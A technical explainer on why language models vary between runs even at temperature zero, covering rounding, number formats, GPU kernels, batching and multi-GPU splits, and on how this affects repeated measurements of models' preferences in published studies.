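# Why language models vary at temperature zero, and what that does to repeated measurements of their preferences

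## Temperature zero and what a repeated measurement assumes

A large language model is a program that reads text and scores every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice among those tokens is. At temperature zero the model always picks the token with the highest score, so the same question should get the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts.

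The variation matters most to people who measure models' preferences. Researchers increasingly ask models thousands of short either-or questions, often only once each, and infer from the replies which outcomes, values or films a model ranks highest. If the same questions get different replies the next day, part of the ranking depends only on when the researchers asked them.

### From scores to a chosen token

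At each step the model produces one number per token in its vocabulary. This raw score is the logit. Software turns the logits into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which engineers call sampling. The temperature divides every logit before anything else happens. A high value shrinks the differences between tokens and a low value stretches them.

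Suppose a question asks for "A" or "B", and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next: "A" with a logit of 2.0, "B" with 1.0, and "I", the first word of a refusal, with 0.0.

| Temperature | "A" | "B" | "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 0 |
| limit at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The logits of "A" and "B" differ by 1, so "B" is always $e^{-1/T}$ times as likely as "A". At a temperature of 0.1 that is about one chance in 22,000, and it goes on shrinking as the temperature falls. In the limit all the probability sits on "A", and a lottery in which one ticket holds every number involves no luck. The formula itself breaks down at exactly zero, because it would divide by zero, so software skips it and simply takes the token with the highest logit. This is greedy decoding. (If two logits tie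 exactly, the program needs some fixed rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary.)

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, treat temperature zero as identical to picking the largest logit. Getting a commercial provider to do this can take an extra setting. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, set the temperature to 0 and top_p to 0.01. The top_p parameter limits the draw to the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least the given share, so at 0.01 the group almost always contains a single token.

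Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, however small its lead. In the example, raising the logit of "B" from 1.0 to 1.999 leaves the answer as "A" every time, while raising it to 2.001 makes the answer "B" every time. The choice is no longer random, but when two logits are close, a very small change in either can reverse it. Greedy decoding does not affect whether the logits are the same on a second run.

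### Prompts, servers and batches

A model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt, many tokens at a time, stores the intermediate results in memory, and computes the logits for the first new token. In the second, called decode, it adds the chosen token to the text and processes only that token, reusing the stored results, to compute the logits for the next one. It repeats the decode step until it produces a marker that ends the reply.

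When a preference study demands a bare "A" or "B", the answer comes straight from prefill and depends on a single comparison of logits. Many studies now let the model reason first. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 768 tokens of reasoning before the letter, arguing that a one-token reply keeps the model from engaging with the situation in the prompt. The letter then depends on several hundred earlier token choices, and changing any one of them changes the text that all the later choices are based on.

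Most researchers use a model that a provider runs on its own servers. They send prompts to an endpoint, which is a network address for one or more of those servers. A server is most efficient when it processes many requests together, so it gathers the waiting requests and passes them through the model as one batch. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a user cannot see or control.

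Thinking Machines argue that the same server can correctly be described as both deterministic and nondeterministic. It is deterministic in the sense that it would return exactly the same outputs if it received exactly the same collection of requests twice. But a user supplies only one of those requests and doesn't know the others, which change from minute to minute, and the reply may change with them. The other requests in a batch would not affect the logits for the user's request if computers did exact arithmetic, but they can because computers round their results.

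### From either-or questions to a preference scale

Early studies of models' values mostly used questionnaires written for people. Trhlik and colleagues recount that these worked poorly because scores changed with the language of the prompt, the response format and the order of the questions. Later work turned to forced-choice items, which state two options and tell the model to name one. Mazeika and colleagues' template describes two states of the world, asks which the model would prefer, and requests only "A" or "B" in reply. Their 500 outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth.

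Some models favour a particular answer letter, so researchers ask each question again with the options swapped. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose between a car and various sums of money. At $3,000, it answered "A" regardless of which option was listed first. In both orders, it took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference when the format doesn't let it say so. In support, they report that averaging over the two orders makes a preference scale better at predicting unseen choices. The pattern could equally be described as a bias towards a letter that appears only when the options are close. On either reading, when the options are closely balanced, an answer to a single ordering gives little information about the options themselves.

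An option's win rate is the share of its comparisons in which it is chosen, pooled across replies. The $3,000 in the example is chosen in one of two replies, so its win rate is 0.5. Win rates can also describe groups of options. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models which of two films they preferred. GPT-5.4 chose critically acclaimed but commercially obscure films over box-office hits without critical standing in 87.8 percent of such pairings.

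A win rate depends on the opponents an option happened to meet, so most studies go on to fit a scale. The Bradley–Terry model, which Jee and Shaw use, gives each film $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and sets the chance that it beats film $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

so that a film of strength 3 should beat a film of strength 1 three times in four. A computer then searches for the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices. Mazeika and colleagues use a relative of this model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the chance that a model picks outcome 1 over outcome 2 is

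$$P_{12} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

with $\Phi$ standing for the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal utilities come out at one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as the first pulls ahead. Mahajan and colleagues use both simple win rates and Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. When a model picks an action in one of their 3,000 moral dilemmas, the values behind that action score a win and the values behind the other a loss.

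Greedy decoding is a slightly awkward fit for these formulas. If researchers ask about each pair once, every observation is a plain win or loss, and a film that never loses has no finite Bradley–Terry strength. Jee and Shaw handle this by adding small artificial counts to the records. A fitted probability of 75 percent from such data summarizes how consistently one film's results fit with those of its opponents. It does not mean that the model would give a different answer one time in four.

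The choice of pairs can also make repeated runs differ. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to compare exhaustively, so Mazeika and colleagues fit a provisional scale and then look for new pairs among outcomes that are close together on it and have had few comparisons. Jee and Shaw likewise move from broad coverage to films of similar strength. This is statistically sensible, because a lopsided comparison adds little information, but it also produces more near-ties, where a small disturbance is most likely to change the reply. Since earlier replies determine which pairs come next, one changed reply can also lead to different questions in two runs.

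### Why researchers choose temperature zero

One reason to use temperature zero is that it requires fewer calls. Mazeika and colleagues ran most prompts ten times at temperature 1.0 and counted the replies. Ten draws still give an imprecise estimate. If the model is evenly split on an item, the standard error of the estimated share is about 0.16. At temperature zero, a single call appears to settle the item, which makes a study like Jee and Shaw's, with 20,000 comparisons for each of eight models, affordable.

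The drawback is that a greedy reply shows which option the model prefers but not how strongly. In the three-token example, "A" beats "B" by 73 to 27 at temperature 1, leaving refusals aside, but the greedy reply would be the same if "A" won 99 times in 100. This loss of information may be minor for average utilities. Mazeika and colleagues refitted their scale at several temperatures for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the average utilities correlated above 0.99.

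The other reason is reproducibility. Mahajan and colleagues say that because they decode deterministically, their value rankings are "highly stable across identical runs" and reflect the model's propensities rather than generation noise. They infer this from the setting and do not cite a second run. Their argument rules out noise from random draws, but ruling out all noise also requires a second run to rank the same token first at every step that matters. The logits can differ slightly between runs, as long as no difference is large enough to reverse the order of the two leading tokens. This is a safe assumption for a one-letter reply to a question where the model strongly favors one answer, but it is much less safe for a near-tie or for a letter that follows 700 tokens of reasoning.

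Other researchers qualify the assumption of determinism or test it. *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on art history, runs Anthropic's Claude models at temperature 0 and describes the outputs as only "near-deterministic". *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, repeats its pairwise judgements ten times at temperature zero to measure how much instability greedy decoding removes. Jee and Shaw asked sample pairs ten times each before trusting their main results, and three of their eight models answered identically every time.

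*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) compares seven versions of a statement, each more attractive than the last, with 30 fixed alternatives, ten times in each option order, all at temperature 0. If greedy decoding were perfectly repeatable, all ten trials in one order would give the same reply, so the pooled win rate could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and nine calls in ten would be redundant. The repeats may be left over from the earlier protocol that the paper adapted, which ran at temperature 1.0. But any variation between repeats can affect the paper's main test of coherence, which requires that the win rate never fall from one version to the next. If two neighbouring versions would otherwise both have a win rate of 1.0, one stray reply among the twenty for the more attractive version is enough to fail the test.

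### Four reasons for a changed answer

Random sampling is the most familiar reason a model's answers vary, and it is intended at any temperature above zero. Setting the temperature to zero removes it, if the setting takes effect. Published accounts disagree about whether GPT-5.x models allow this. *EduArt* states that they do not offer temperature as a setting and ran them at the provider's default of 1, but Jee and Shaw report temperature 0 for GPT-5.4, as do Ajayi and colleagues. Availability may depend on the exact version or on whether the model is reasoning, but none of the three papers says so. When a methods section reports a temperature of zero, it is worth checking that the provider accepted the setting.

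A change to the prompt is easy to overlook when it looks harmless. Swapping the options makes a new prompt, and so does rewording the question or asking it in the middle of another task. Trhlik and colleagues compared the effects of temperature, wording and the surrounding task (the same choice within a Reddit post or a news article, for example) by varying each separately. Many studies make such changes unintentionally. Jee and Shaw randomise the option order on every query, so two of their five runs may show a model the same pair of films in different orders, and a different reply may then have nothing to do with the server.

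The model or its configuration may also have changed. Providers retire models, update them and alter the software that serves them. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) went back after eight months to 50 models that had answered questionnaires about their inner lives, and found 41 still available. Scores on the repeated items correlated at 0.93 with the old ones despite the providers' changes. This is reassuring about the averages over 24 items that they compared, but much less so about any single answer. They also ran the models at temperature 1.0, so the comparison includes sampling noise. The configuration also includes whatever reads the replies. Mahajan and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to sort each reply into a category, so their scores also depend on a second model with its own server.

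Even when the prompt is identical, the model and its settings have not changed, and nothing is drawn at random, outputs can still vary because of numerical differences in serving. The server computes slightly different logits for the same text, which can swap the order of the top two tokens at some position. On their own hardware, researchers can hold the other three causes fixed and study this one alone. With a hosted endpoint, they can send identical requests within a few minutes of each other, which makes a silent update unlikely but does not rule it out.

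## Rounding, number formats and hardware

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store fractional numbers in a form much like scientific notation, with a few significant digits, called the mantissa, and an exponent that places the point. Thinking Machines illustrates this floating-point format with a toy version that keeps three decimal digits. It can hold 1230 and 23.4 exactly, but their sum, 1253.4, needs five digits, so the computer rounds it to 1250.

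Adding 4 to 1230 three times in the same format gives 1230, because each sum is 1234, which rounds back to 1230. If the computer adds the fours together first, they make 12, and 1230 plus 12 is 1242, which rounds to 1240. Addition in exact arithmetic is associative, meaning that $(a+b)+c$ always equals $a+(b+c)$, but floating-point addition is not.

The effect can be much larger. A standard 64-bit number has about 16 significant digits, and near $10^{20}$ the neighbouring values it can represent lie 16,384 apart. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ therefore changes nothing, and

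$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{while}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

Thinking Machines also took eight numbers that should add up to zero and summed them in 10,000 random orders. They got 102 different answers, all within $10^{-16}$ of zero. Running a language model involves many such sums, because each number a matrix multiplication produces is the total of many products, often thousands.

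### Three number formats

Real formats are binary. Each uses one bit for the sign and divides the rest between the exponent and the mantissa. The exponent bits determine how large or small a number can get, and the mantissa bits determine how finely the format divides that range. In a format with $m$ mantissa bits, neighbouring numbers between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ are $2^{e-m}$ apart, a distance called the grid step.

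| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Grid step between 1 and 2 | Grid step between 8 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.0625 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0078 |
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.00000095 |

Most models run in bf16, which takes half the memory of fp32 and covers the same range, but with wider gaps between the values it can represent. A server that stores logits in bf16 rounds both 12.38 and 12.40 to 12.375, creating an exact tie. If the second logit comes out as 12.41 on another run, it rounds to 12.4375, so a difference of 0.01 between runs becomes 0.0625.

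*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of summing 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In bf16, adding the two small numbers together before adding 1.0 gives 1.0078, while adding them to 1.0 one at a time gives 1.0. In fp32 both orders give the same result, though the paper has another set of three numbers for which the fp32 results differ in the last bit.

To limit rounding error, engineers commonly keep the running total of a long sum in fp32 and round it to 16 bits only at the end, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) note in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. A different order of addition then changes only the last few bits of the fp32 total, and the final rounding often removes the difference. But if the total lies close to the midpoint between two neighbouring 16-bit values, the difference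 can change which one it rounds to, and the result moves by the full gap between them. The next layer takes that result as its input.

### Do GPU threads finish in a random order?

Rounding makes the order of addition matter, but it doesn't explain why the order changes between runs. The usual explanation involves the GPU, the graphics processor on which most models run, which works on thousands of threads at once. If it adds their results in the order they finish, and that order depends on small differences in timing, each run can add the same numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines call this the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis, and the passage they quote to illustrate it also appears in Yuan and colleagues' paper.

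GPUs have an operation, called an atomic add, that includes every core's number in the total but adds the numbers in an unpredictable order. To test whether this matters in practice, Thinking Machines repeatedly multiplied the same two 2,048-by-2,048 bf16 matrices on a GPU and compared 1,000 results with the first. All were identical to the last bit, even though the GPU had used rounded numbers and many threads.

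Their explanation is that a normal forward pass (one run of the model from its input to the logits) contains no atomic adds. A batch usually offers enough separate sums for each core to take whole ones, so the cores have nothing to combine. Where several cores must share one sum of 100 numbers, they can add five groups of 20 and then combine the five subtotals in a fixed order. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, working on a different remedy for the problem, also state that the kernels in the forward pass do without atomic operations. (A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU.)

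Some kernels are exceptions, because they add numbers in an order that can change between runs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes split-K, which divides a long sum among several parts of the GPU. The classic version merges the subtotals by atomic adds in whatever order they arrive. Zhang and colleagues also attribute variation in split-K to thread scheduling, and Thinking Machines concedes that a few matrix-multiplication kernels are not repeatable. Nobody can rule out random order for a server without knowing which kernels it runs.

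The rival account is that the order of addition changes only when the shape of the batch changes. The two accounts are hard to tell apart from outside, because a busy server has both more concurrent work and different batches. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) still give concurrent processes on the GPU as the cause. They ran each test question 50 times, in batches filled with other randomly chosen questions, and measured how much the token probabilities changed. But they report no control that repeated an identical batch, so their measurements fit either account.

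To separate the effects of random order from those of batching, an experimenter should repeat an identical batch on the same machine and compare the bits. Differences between the repeats would point to random order. If differences appear only when the other requests in the batch change, the batch is responsible. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, come close to this design. They ran each text alone twice and then in a batch. Repeating the text alone produced no token flips (steps at which the top token changes although the preceding text is the same) in any valid run, while batching produced hundreds. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 also gave exactly the same number of flips and the same largest disturbance, which would be unlikely if the order were random. The design still lacks a repeat of the full batch, which is needed because a text that runs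 alone has no other requests to compete with.

Cooper and colleagues ran three models three times each on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Each batch could hold 32 requests, so all the problems could run together every time. Two of the models wrote the same 30 solutions in all three runs on any one GPU, but their solutions to every problem differed between at least two types of GPU. Random thread order should have made the runs on the same GPU differ too. The third model, Llama-3.2-3B, differed in 18 percent of its same-GPU comparisons. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to changes in which requests are batched together, but don't examine this case separately. On the whole, the evidence favours batching over thread order as the cause of variation between runs, at least for the common kernels.

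### How much the format matters

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also measured the same disturbance in all three formats. Their paper is a preprint, and its evidence is narrow. They tested mostly small models and mainly prefill steps, on two types of NVIDIA GPU with some checks on an Apple machine. They compared the formats on only one GPU and one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. At each of 32,640 steps, they measured the logit gap, the difference between the two highest logits, both when the text ran alone and when it ran in a batch of 32.

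| Format | Token flips | Standard deviation of the change in the gap | Smallest non-zero change |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 320 | 0.084 | 0.0625 |
| fp16 | 45 | 0.011 | 0.0078 |
| fp32 | 0 | 0.000012 | 0.000001 |

The smallest change is 8 times as large in bf16 as in fp16, and 8,192 times as large in fp16 as in fp32. These ratios match the mantissa lengths, since fp16 has three more bits than bf16, which divides the grid step by $2^3$, and fp32 has thirteen more than fp16, which divides it by $2^{13}$. The match is nearly automatic, because two different numbers on a grid can't differ by less than one step, though Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty present it as a finding.

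The standard deviations are a better test. They shrink by a factor of 7.9 from bf16 to fp16, as predicted, but by a factor of only about 870 from fp16 to fp32, roughly a tenth of what the longer mantissa would suggest. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty explain that the coarse grid of the 16-bit formats hides the underlying error, and about half of all steps show no change at all. The fp32 grid is fine enough to show the error that accumulates over many additions.

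The table shows zero flips in fp32, but this doesn't mean that fp32 never flips a token. If flips become rarer in proportion to the size of the disturbance, 45 flips in fp16 would correspond to about 0.05 in fp32, and an experiment of this size would almost certainly find none.

### Twelve ways to run the same test

Yuan and colleagues asked what such disturbances do to complete answers. They took four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them trained to reason at length before answering, and gave them five benchmarks of mathematics and programming problems. Every model answered every problem by greedy decoding in 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They repeated all of this in each of the three formats. The results for one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, show the pattern:

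| Format | AIME'24 accuracy, standard deviation | MATH500 accuracy, standard deviation | AIME'24 answer length, mean standard deviation | MATH500 problems with any difference in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 9,190 tokens | 99.6% |
| fp16 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points | 5,990 tokens | 86.0% |
| fp32 | 0 | 0.12 points | 0 | 5.8% |

The first number in the table, which later papers often quote, is a standard deviation across the 12 settings. Yuan and colleagues describe it in their abstract as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", and Cooper and colleagues repeat that accuracy "varies by up to 9%", which sounds like the gap between the best and worst results. That gap is considerably wider. On the six A100 settings alone, the model scored between 36.7 and 53.3 percent. The L40S settings had a standard deviation of 11.8 points, which is only possible for six scores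 if the best and worst are at least 23 points apart.

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so 23 points is seven problems. This is also the most extreme case in the study. Of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark in bf16, one other, also on AIME'24, reaches 4.6 points, and the remaining 18 stay below 2.4. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy has a standard deviation of about one point, even though almost every output differs somewhere. Many of these differences in wording don't affect the final answer or cancel out in the average.

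The "9,000 tokens difference" in answer length reported in the abstract is also a standard deviation, calculated for each problem across the 12 settings and then averaged over the problems. The two models without long reasoning varied far less, by 211 and 119 tokens on AIME'24 in bf16. Part of that gap comes from the token limits, which Yuan and colleagues set at 32,768 for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

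fp16 usually falls between the other formats, but not always. The other reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, had a standard deviation of 6.0 points on AIME'24 in fp16 and 4.6 in bf16. With so few problems, the ordering of two such numbers doesn't mean much. The drop to fp32 is beyond doubt: no standard deviation of accuracy exceeds 0.8 points on any benchmark, and on AIME'24 all four are zero apart from rounding in the calculation itself.

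In fp32, a researcher will usually get the same score again but may not get the same text. The paper's appendix reports that 5.8 percent of the MATH500 problems still produced more than one text, though its main text gives 2.2 percent. On the hardest programming benchmark, 24 and 30 percent of problems did so for the two reasoning models.

Yuan and colleagues always compare different settings, so they don't measure what happens when a setting stays the same. Their results apply to a preference study that moves to other hardware between its first and second runs, or to an endpoint that sends requests to a mix of machines.

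### Why the type of GPU matters

The same matrix multiplication can add numbers in a different order on different GPUs, because the manufacturer's software library picks the fastest kernel for each GPU and different kernels split up the sums differently. Some software finds the fastest kernel by timing several. When Cooper and colleagues ran such a search for nine matrix shapes on an A100, an L40S and an H100, the result was the same on all three GPUs for only three shapes. Repeating the search on the same GPU changed the result for one of the nine, because the fastest candidates were so close in speed that their ranking changed between runs. A server that repeats the search when it restarts could therefore, in principle, start adding in a different order with no change to its hardware or software.

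Rounding also depends on the circuits. Modern NVIDIA GPUs do most matrix multiplication on special units called tensor cores. NVIDIA doesn't document how these units round internally, and the rounding changes between generations. They also support TF32, a format that rounds inputs to 10 mantissa bits, the same number as fp16. Cooper and colleagues warn that a program nominally running in fp32 may use TF32 unless someone switches it off, sometimes in more than one place.

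Their own tests compared the three GPU types with identical software, prompts and greedy decoding. In bf16, the output text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31 to 100 percent of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. In fp32, the share never exceeded 0.51 percent. GPUs can produce different text from one another even if they are about equally noisy. Fu and colleagues found almost the same amount of variation on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei Ascend 910, and Yuan and colleagues saw only slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S.

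Cooper and colleagues also found a difference that looked like a hardware effect but came from the prompt. The standard template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date, so a set of runs that continued past midnight used two different prompts. Results then differed on up to 37.6 percent of problems between GPUs that otherwise agreed. Anyone who repeats a preference test on another day can be misled in the same way unless they fix the date or compare the exact tokens the model received.

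### Splitting a model over several GPUs

Large models often don't fit on one GPU, and smaller ones can also run faster on several. One common way to divide the work is tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every large weight matrix. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways of slicing. In a column-parallel layer, each GPU fully computes some of the output numbers, and the system then puts them side by side. Since no sum is divided between GPUs, the split doesn't change the order of addition.

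A row-parallel layer cuts through the sums themselves. With $C$ GPUs, each takes a slice $X_i$ of the input and the matching slice $W_i$ of the weights, and the full result is

$$XW = \sum_{i=1}^{C} X_i W_i$$

Each GPU adds up its own share of the numbers, and the GPUs then combine their subtotals in a step called all-reduce. Going from two GPUs to four produces more subtotals, each covering fewer numbers. In the three-digit format from before, a single GPU that adds 1230, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right gets 1230. If two GPUs take two numbers each, one gets 1230 and the other gets 8, which add up to 1240. A typical model performs an all-reduce twice in every layer, once at the end of the attention block and once at the end of the feed-forward block that follows it.

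Outputs can still vary with the number of GPUs even if each GPU's kernels give the same results at any batch size, because the number of subtotals depends on the number of GPUs. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on AIME'24 prompts with 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs, and each configuration gave different outputs. Accuracy varied by more than 4 percent, which the caption of their plot describes as a standard deviation. Using more GPUs doesn't always increase the variation. Yuan and colleagues found that going from two to four usually increased the variation in token probabilities on the L40S but often reduced it on the A100.

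Other ways of dividing the work among GPUs cause fewer problems. If each GPU holds different complete layers and passes its results to the next, each sum is still computed on a single GPU. If each GPU holds a full copy of the model and takes some of the requests, only the batch sizes change. With tensor parallelism, an operator normally fixes the number of GPUs when starting a server, so all requests to that server use the same split. However, an endpoint may send two requests to servers with different splits, and the user can't tell when this happens.

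## Batch size and the kernels that depend on it

A server has run-to-run determinism if it repeats its answers exactly when it receives the same collection of requests twice. Thinking Machines trace the variation that users see even on such a server to its load. The number of people using the service determines the batch size, which determines the order in which the kernels add numbers and therefore how the results are rounded. Users can't see the load, so changes in the answers look random to them. Endpoints that run on CPUs or on TPUs (Google's AI chips) vary for the same reason.

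### A batch that changes with every token

Modern servers usually use continuous batching, which means they admit new requests and drop finished ones between one token and the next (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *CoRun*). A reply with 700 tokens of reasoning can therefore pass through hundreds of different batches. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found that changing the batch size changed between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of tokens in five models. A researcher who sends 1,000 questions at once also creates different batches from one who sends them one by one.

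Gond and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by running 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again with six arriving every second. For most requests, the two replies began with hundreds of identical tokens, and some matched for all 512, but others diverged early. What one user writes doesn't enter the calculation for another. Gond and colleagues explain that the other requests matter only because they change how the GPU divides up the work.

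Batches can vary even on a private machine. Cooper and colleagues used batches of up to 32 problems. Their 30 competition problems all fit into one batch, but their other three benchmarks have hundreds of problems, which had to queue, so the mix in each batch could differ from run to run. On those three benchmarks, the texts differed in between 6 and 25 percent of comparisons on the same GPU.

A kernel is batch-invariant if none of this affects it. Let $F_n$ be a kernel that processes a batch $X$ of $n$ inputs, and $F_m$ the same kernel on a batch $X'$ of $m$ inputs. Zhao and colleagues require that

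$$x_i = x'_j \;\Rightarrow\; F_n(X)_i = F_m(X')_j$$

for all batch sizes and positions, where the second equals sign means equal to the last bit. Many common kernels have only a weaker property, position invariance. They give an input the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the size of the batch stays fixed.

Most operations in a model are batch-invariant without any effort, because they treat each number separately and have no sum to reorder. Thinking Machines identify three that do contain reductions, operations that combine many numbers into one: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention. (The all-reduce between GPUs is another reduction, but it belongs to the way the operator splits the model.)

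### RMSNorm

Inside the model, each token is a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. RMSNorm rescales that list so that its typical size is about one. For a vector $x$ of length $d$ and learned weights $w$, it computes

$$y_k = w_k \, \frac{x_k}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}$$

and the sum of squares is the reduction.

The simplest way to divide this work is to give each GPU core one row, meaning one token's vector, so that each sum is computed within a single core. If there are more rows than cores, a core that finishes one row starts another. The order of addition within each row stays the same, so going from 200 rows to 2,000 doesn't change any row's result.

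A fast kernel groups its additions differently when the batch is small. If each core took whole rows, a batch of one row would leave all but one core idle, so the kernel splits the row among several cores and adds up their subtotals. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four numbers and two cores. In a batch of one, the cores compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$. In a batch of four, each core takes whole rows and computes $((a+b)+c)+d$. The same two groupings gave 1240 and 1230 in the three-digit example with two GPUs.

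### Matrix multiplication

For a matrix multiplication, the batch size is the number of tokens in the pass rather than the number of requests. Each request contributes one token during decode and some or all of its prompt tokens during prefill. Each number in the multiplication's output is a sum of $K$ products, where $K$ is the length of the input vectors.

The GPU divides the output into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to one core, which computes all the sums in it. Thinking Machines gives the example of a 1,024 by 1,024 output divided into 128 by 128 tiles, which makes 64 tiles. The H100 in Cooper and colleagues' tests has 114 cores, so 50 of them would be idle. Split-K gives them work by dividing the $K$ products in each sum into parts. Dividing each sum in two makes 128 pieces of work, but changes the order of addition.

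Cooper and colleagues split the sums into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts for six matrix shapes that occur during decode, and got five different outputs for every shape. They also compared two ways of merging the subtotals. With atomic adds, which merge subtotals in order of arrival, 50 runs gave 50 different results on 15 of 18 combinations of shape and GPU. With a fixed order, all 50 runs agreed on all 18 combinations. So a kernel that changes the number of parts with the batch size loses batch invariance, but it loses run-to-run determinism only if it also merges the subtotals in order of arrival.

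The order of addition can change even when the sum isn't split. Tensor cores multiply a block of numbers in one instruction, and instructions for blocks of different sizes may add the products in different orders. An instruction built for 256 rows wastes seven-eighths of its work on a batch of 32, so the software switches to a smaller one. At a batch size of one, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores at all.

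Thinking Machines demonstrats the combined effect with a short script that multiplies a row of 4,096 numbers by a large matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The largest difference between the two results is 1,669.25, and it is the same each time the script runs. The example exaggerates the effect because its running totals reach about a billion before positive and negative terms nearly cancel, so results no larger than about 1.7 million have the rounding error of much larger numbers.

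More realistic shapes behave the same way on a smaller scale. Cooper and colleagues computed the same row at twelve batch sizes from 1 to 64 with cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library. For every shape on all three GPUs, the row differed from its single-request result at eleven of the twelve sizes. The twelfth was presumably the single request itself. Converting the weights to fp32 made the differences much smaller but did not remove them. The test compared each batch size only with a batch of one, so it doesn't show how many of the eleven results differ from one another.

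### Attention

Attention lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes a new one. For each earlier token, the server stores two vectors, a key and a value, in the KV cache. It multiplies the new token's query vector with each key to get a weight. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. This sum covers all the preceding text, so it gets longer as the conversation grows.

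Kernels often divide the work by query, with each core handling its queries from start to finish. During decode, however, each request has only one query, so a few long conversations would occupy a few cores for a long time. Split-KV, also known as FlashDecoding, therefore cuts the stored text into pieces and merges the partial results. If a text has 1,000 stored positions and it takes four pieces to fill the GPU, each piece covers 250. The number of pieces depends on how much other work is in the batch.

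*God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) includes the code for a kernel that makes this choice with a few lines of arithmetic. The kernel divides a fixed target for total parallel work by eight times the batch size, with a maximum of 64 pieces per request. The following numbers come from working through that code for a request whose cache fills 576 pages (fixed-size blocks of the cache), in a batch whose requests average at least 32 pages.

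| Requests in the batch | Pieces per request | Pages in each piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 9 |
| 8 | 9 | 64 |
| 32 | 3 | 192 |
| 64 | 2 | 288 |
| 66 or more | 1 | 576 |

The lengths of the other requests in a batch can also change the rounding in a request, even when the batch size stays the same. If the other 31 requests in a batch of 32 are short enough to bring the average below 32 pages, the kernel halves its target and makes two pieces instead of three.

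An AI agent wrote this kernel, but other kernels follow the same principle. According to Thinking Machines, the scheduler in FlashInfer, a library of attention kernels, also picks the piece size based on how much work would fill the GPU. Zhao and colleagues list FlashAttention, another common kernel, as batch-invariant when split-KV is off. When it is on, they count the kernel as neither batch-invariant nor position-invariant.

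Chunked prefill adds a further dependence. A server can process a long prompt in chunks, alongside other users' decode steps, so that the prompt doesn't hold them up. The 1,000th token of a prompt may then go through attention together with the 999 before it, or after some or all of them are already in the cache. A batch-invariant kernel has to add in the same order in every case.

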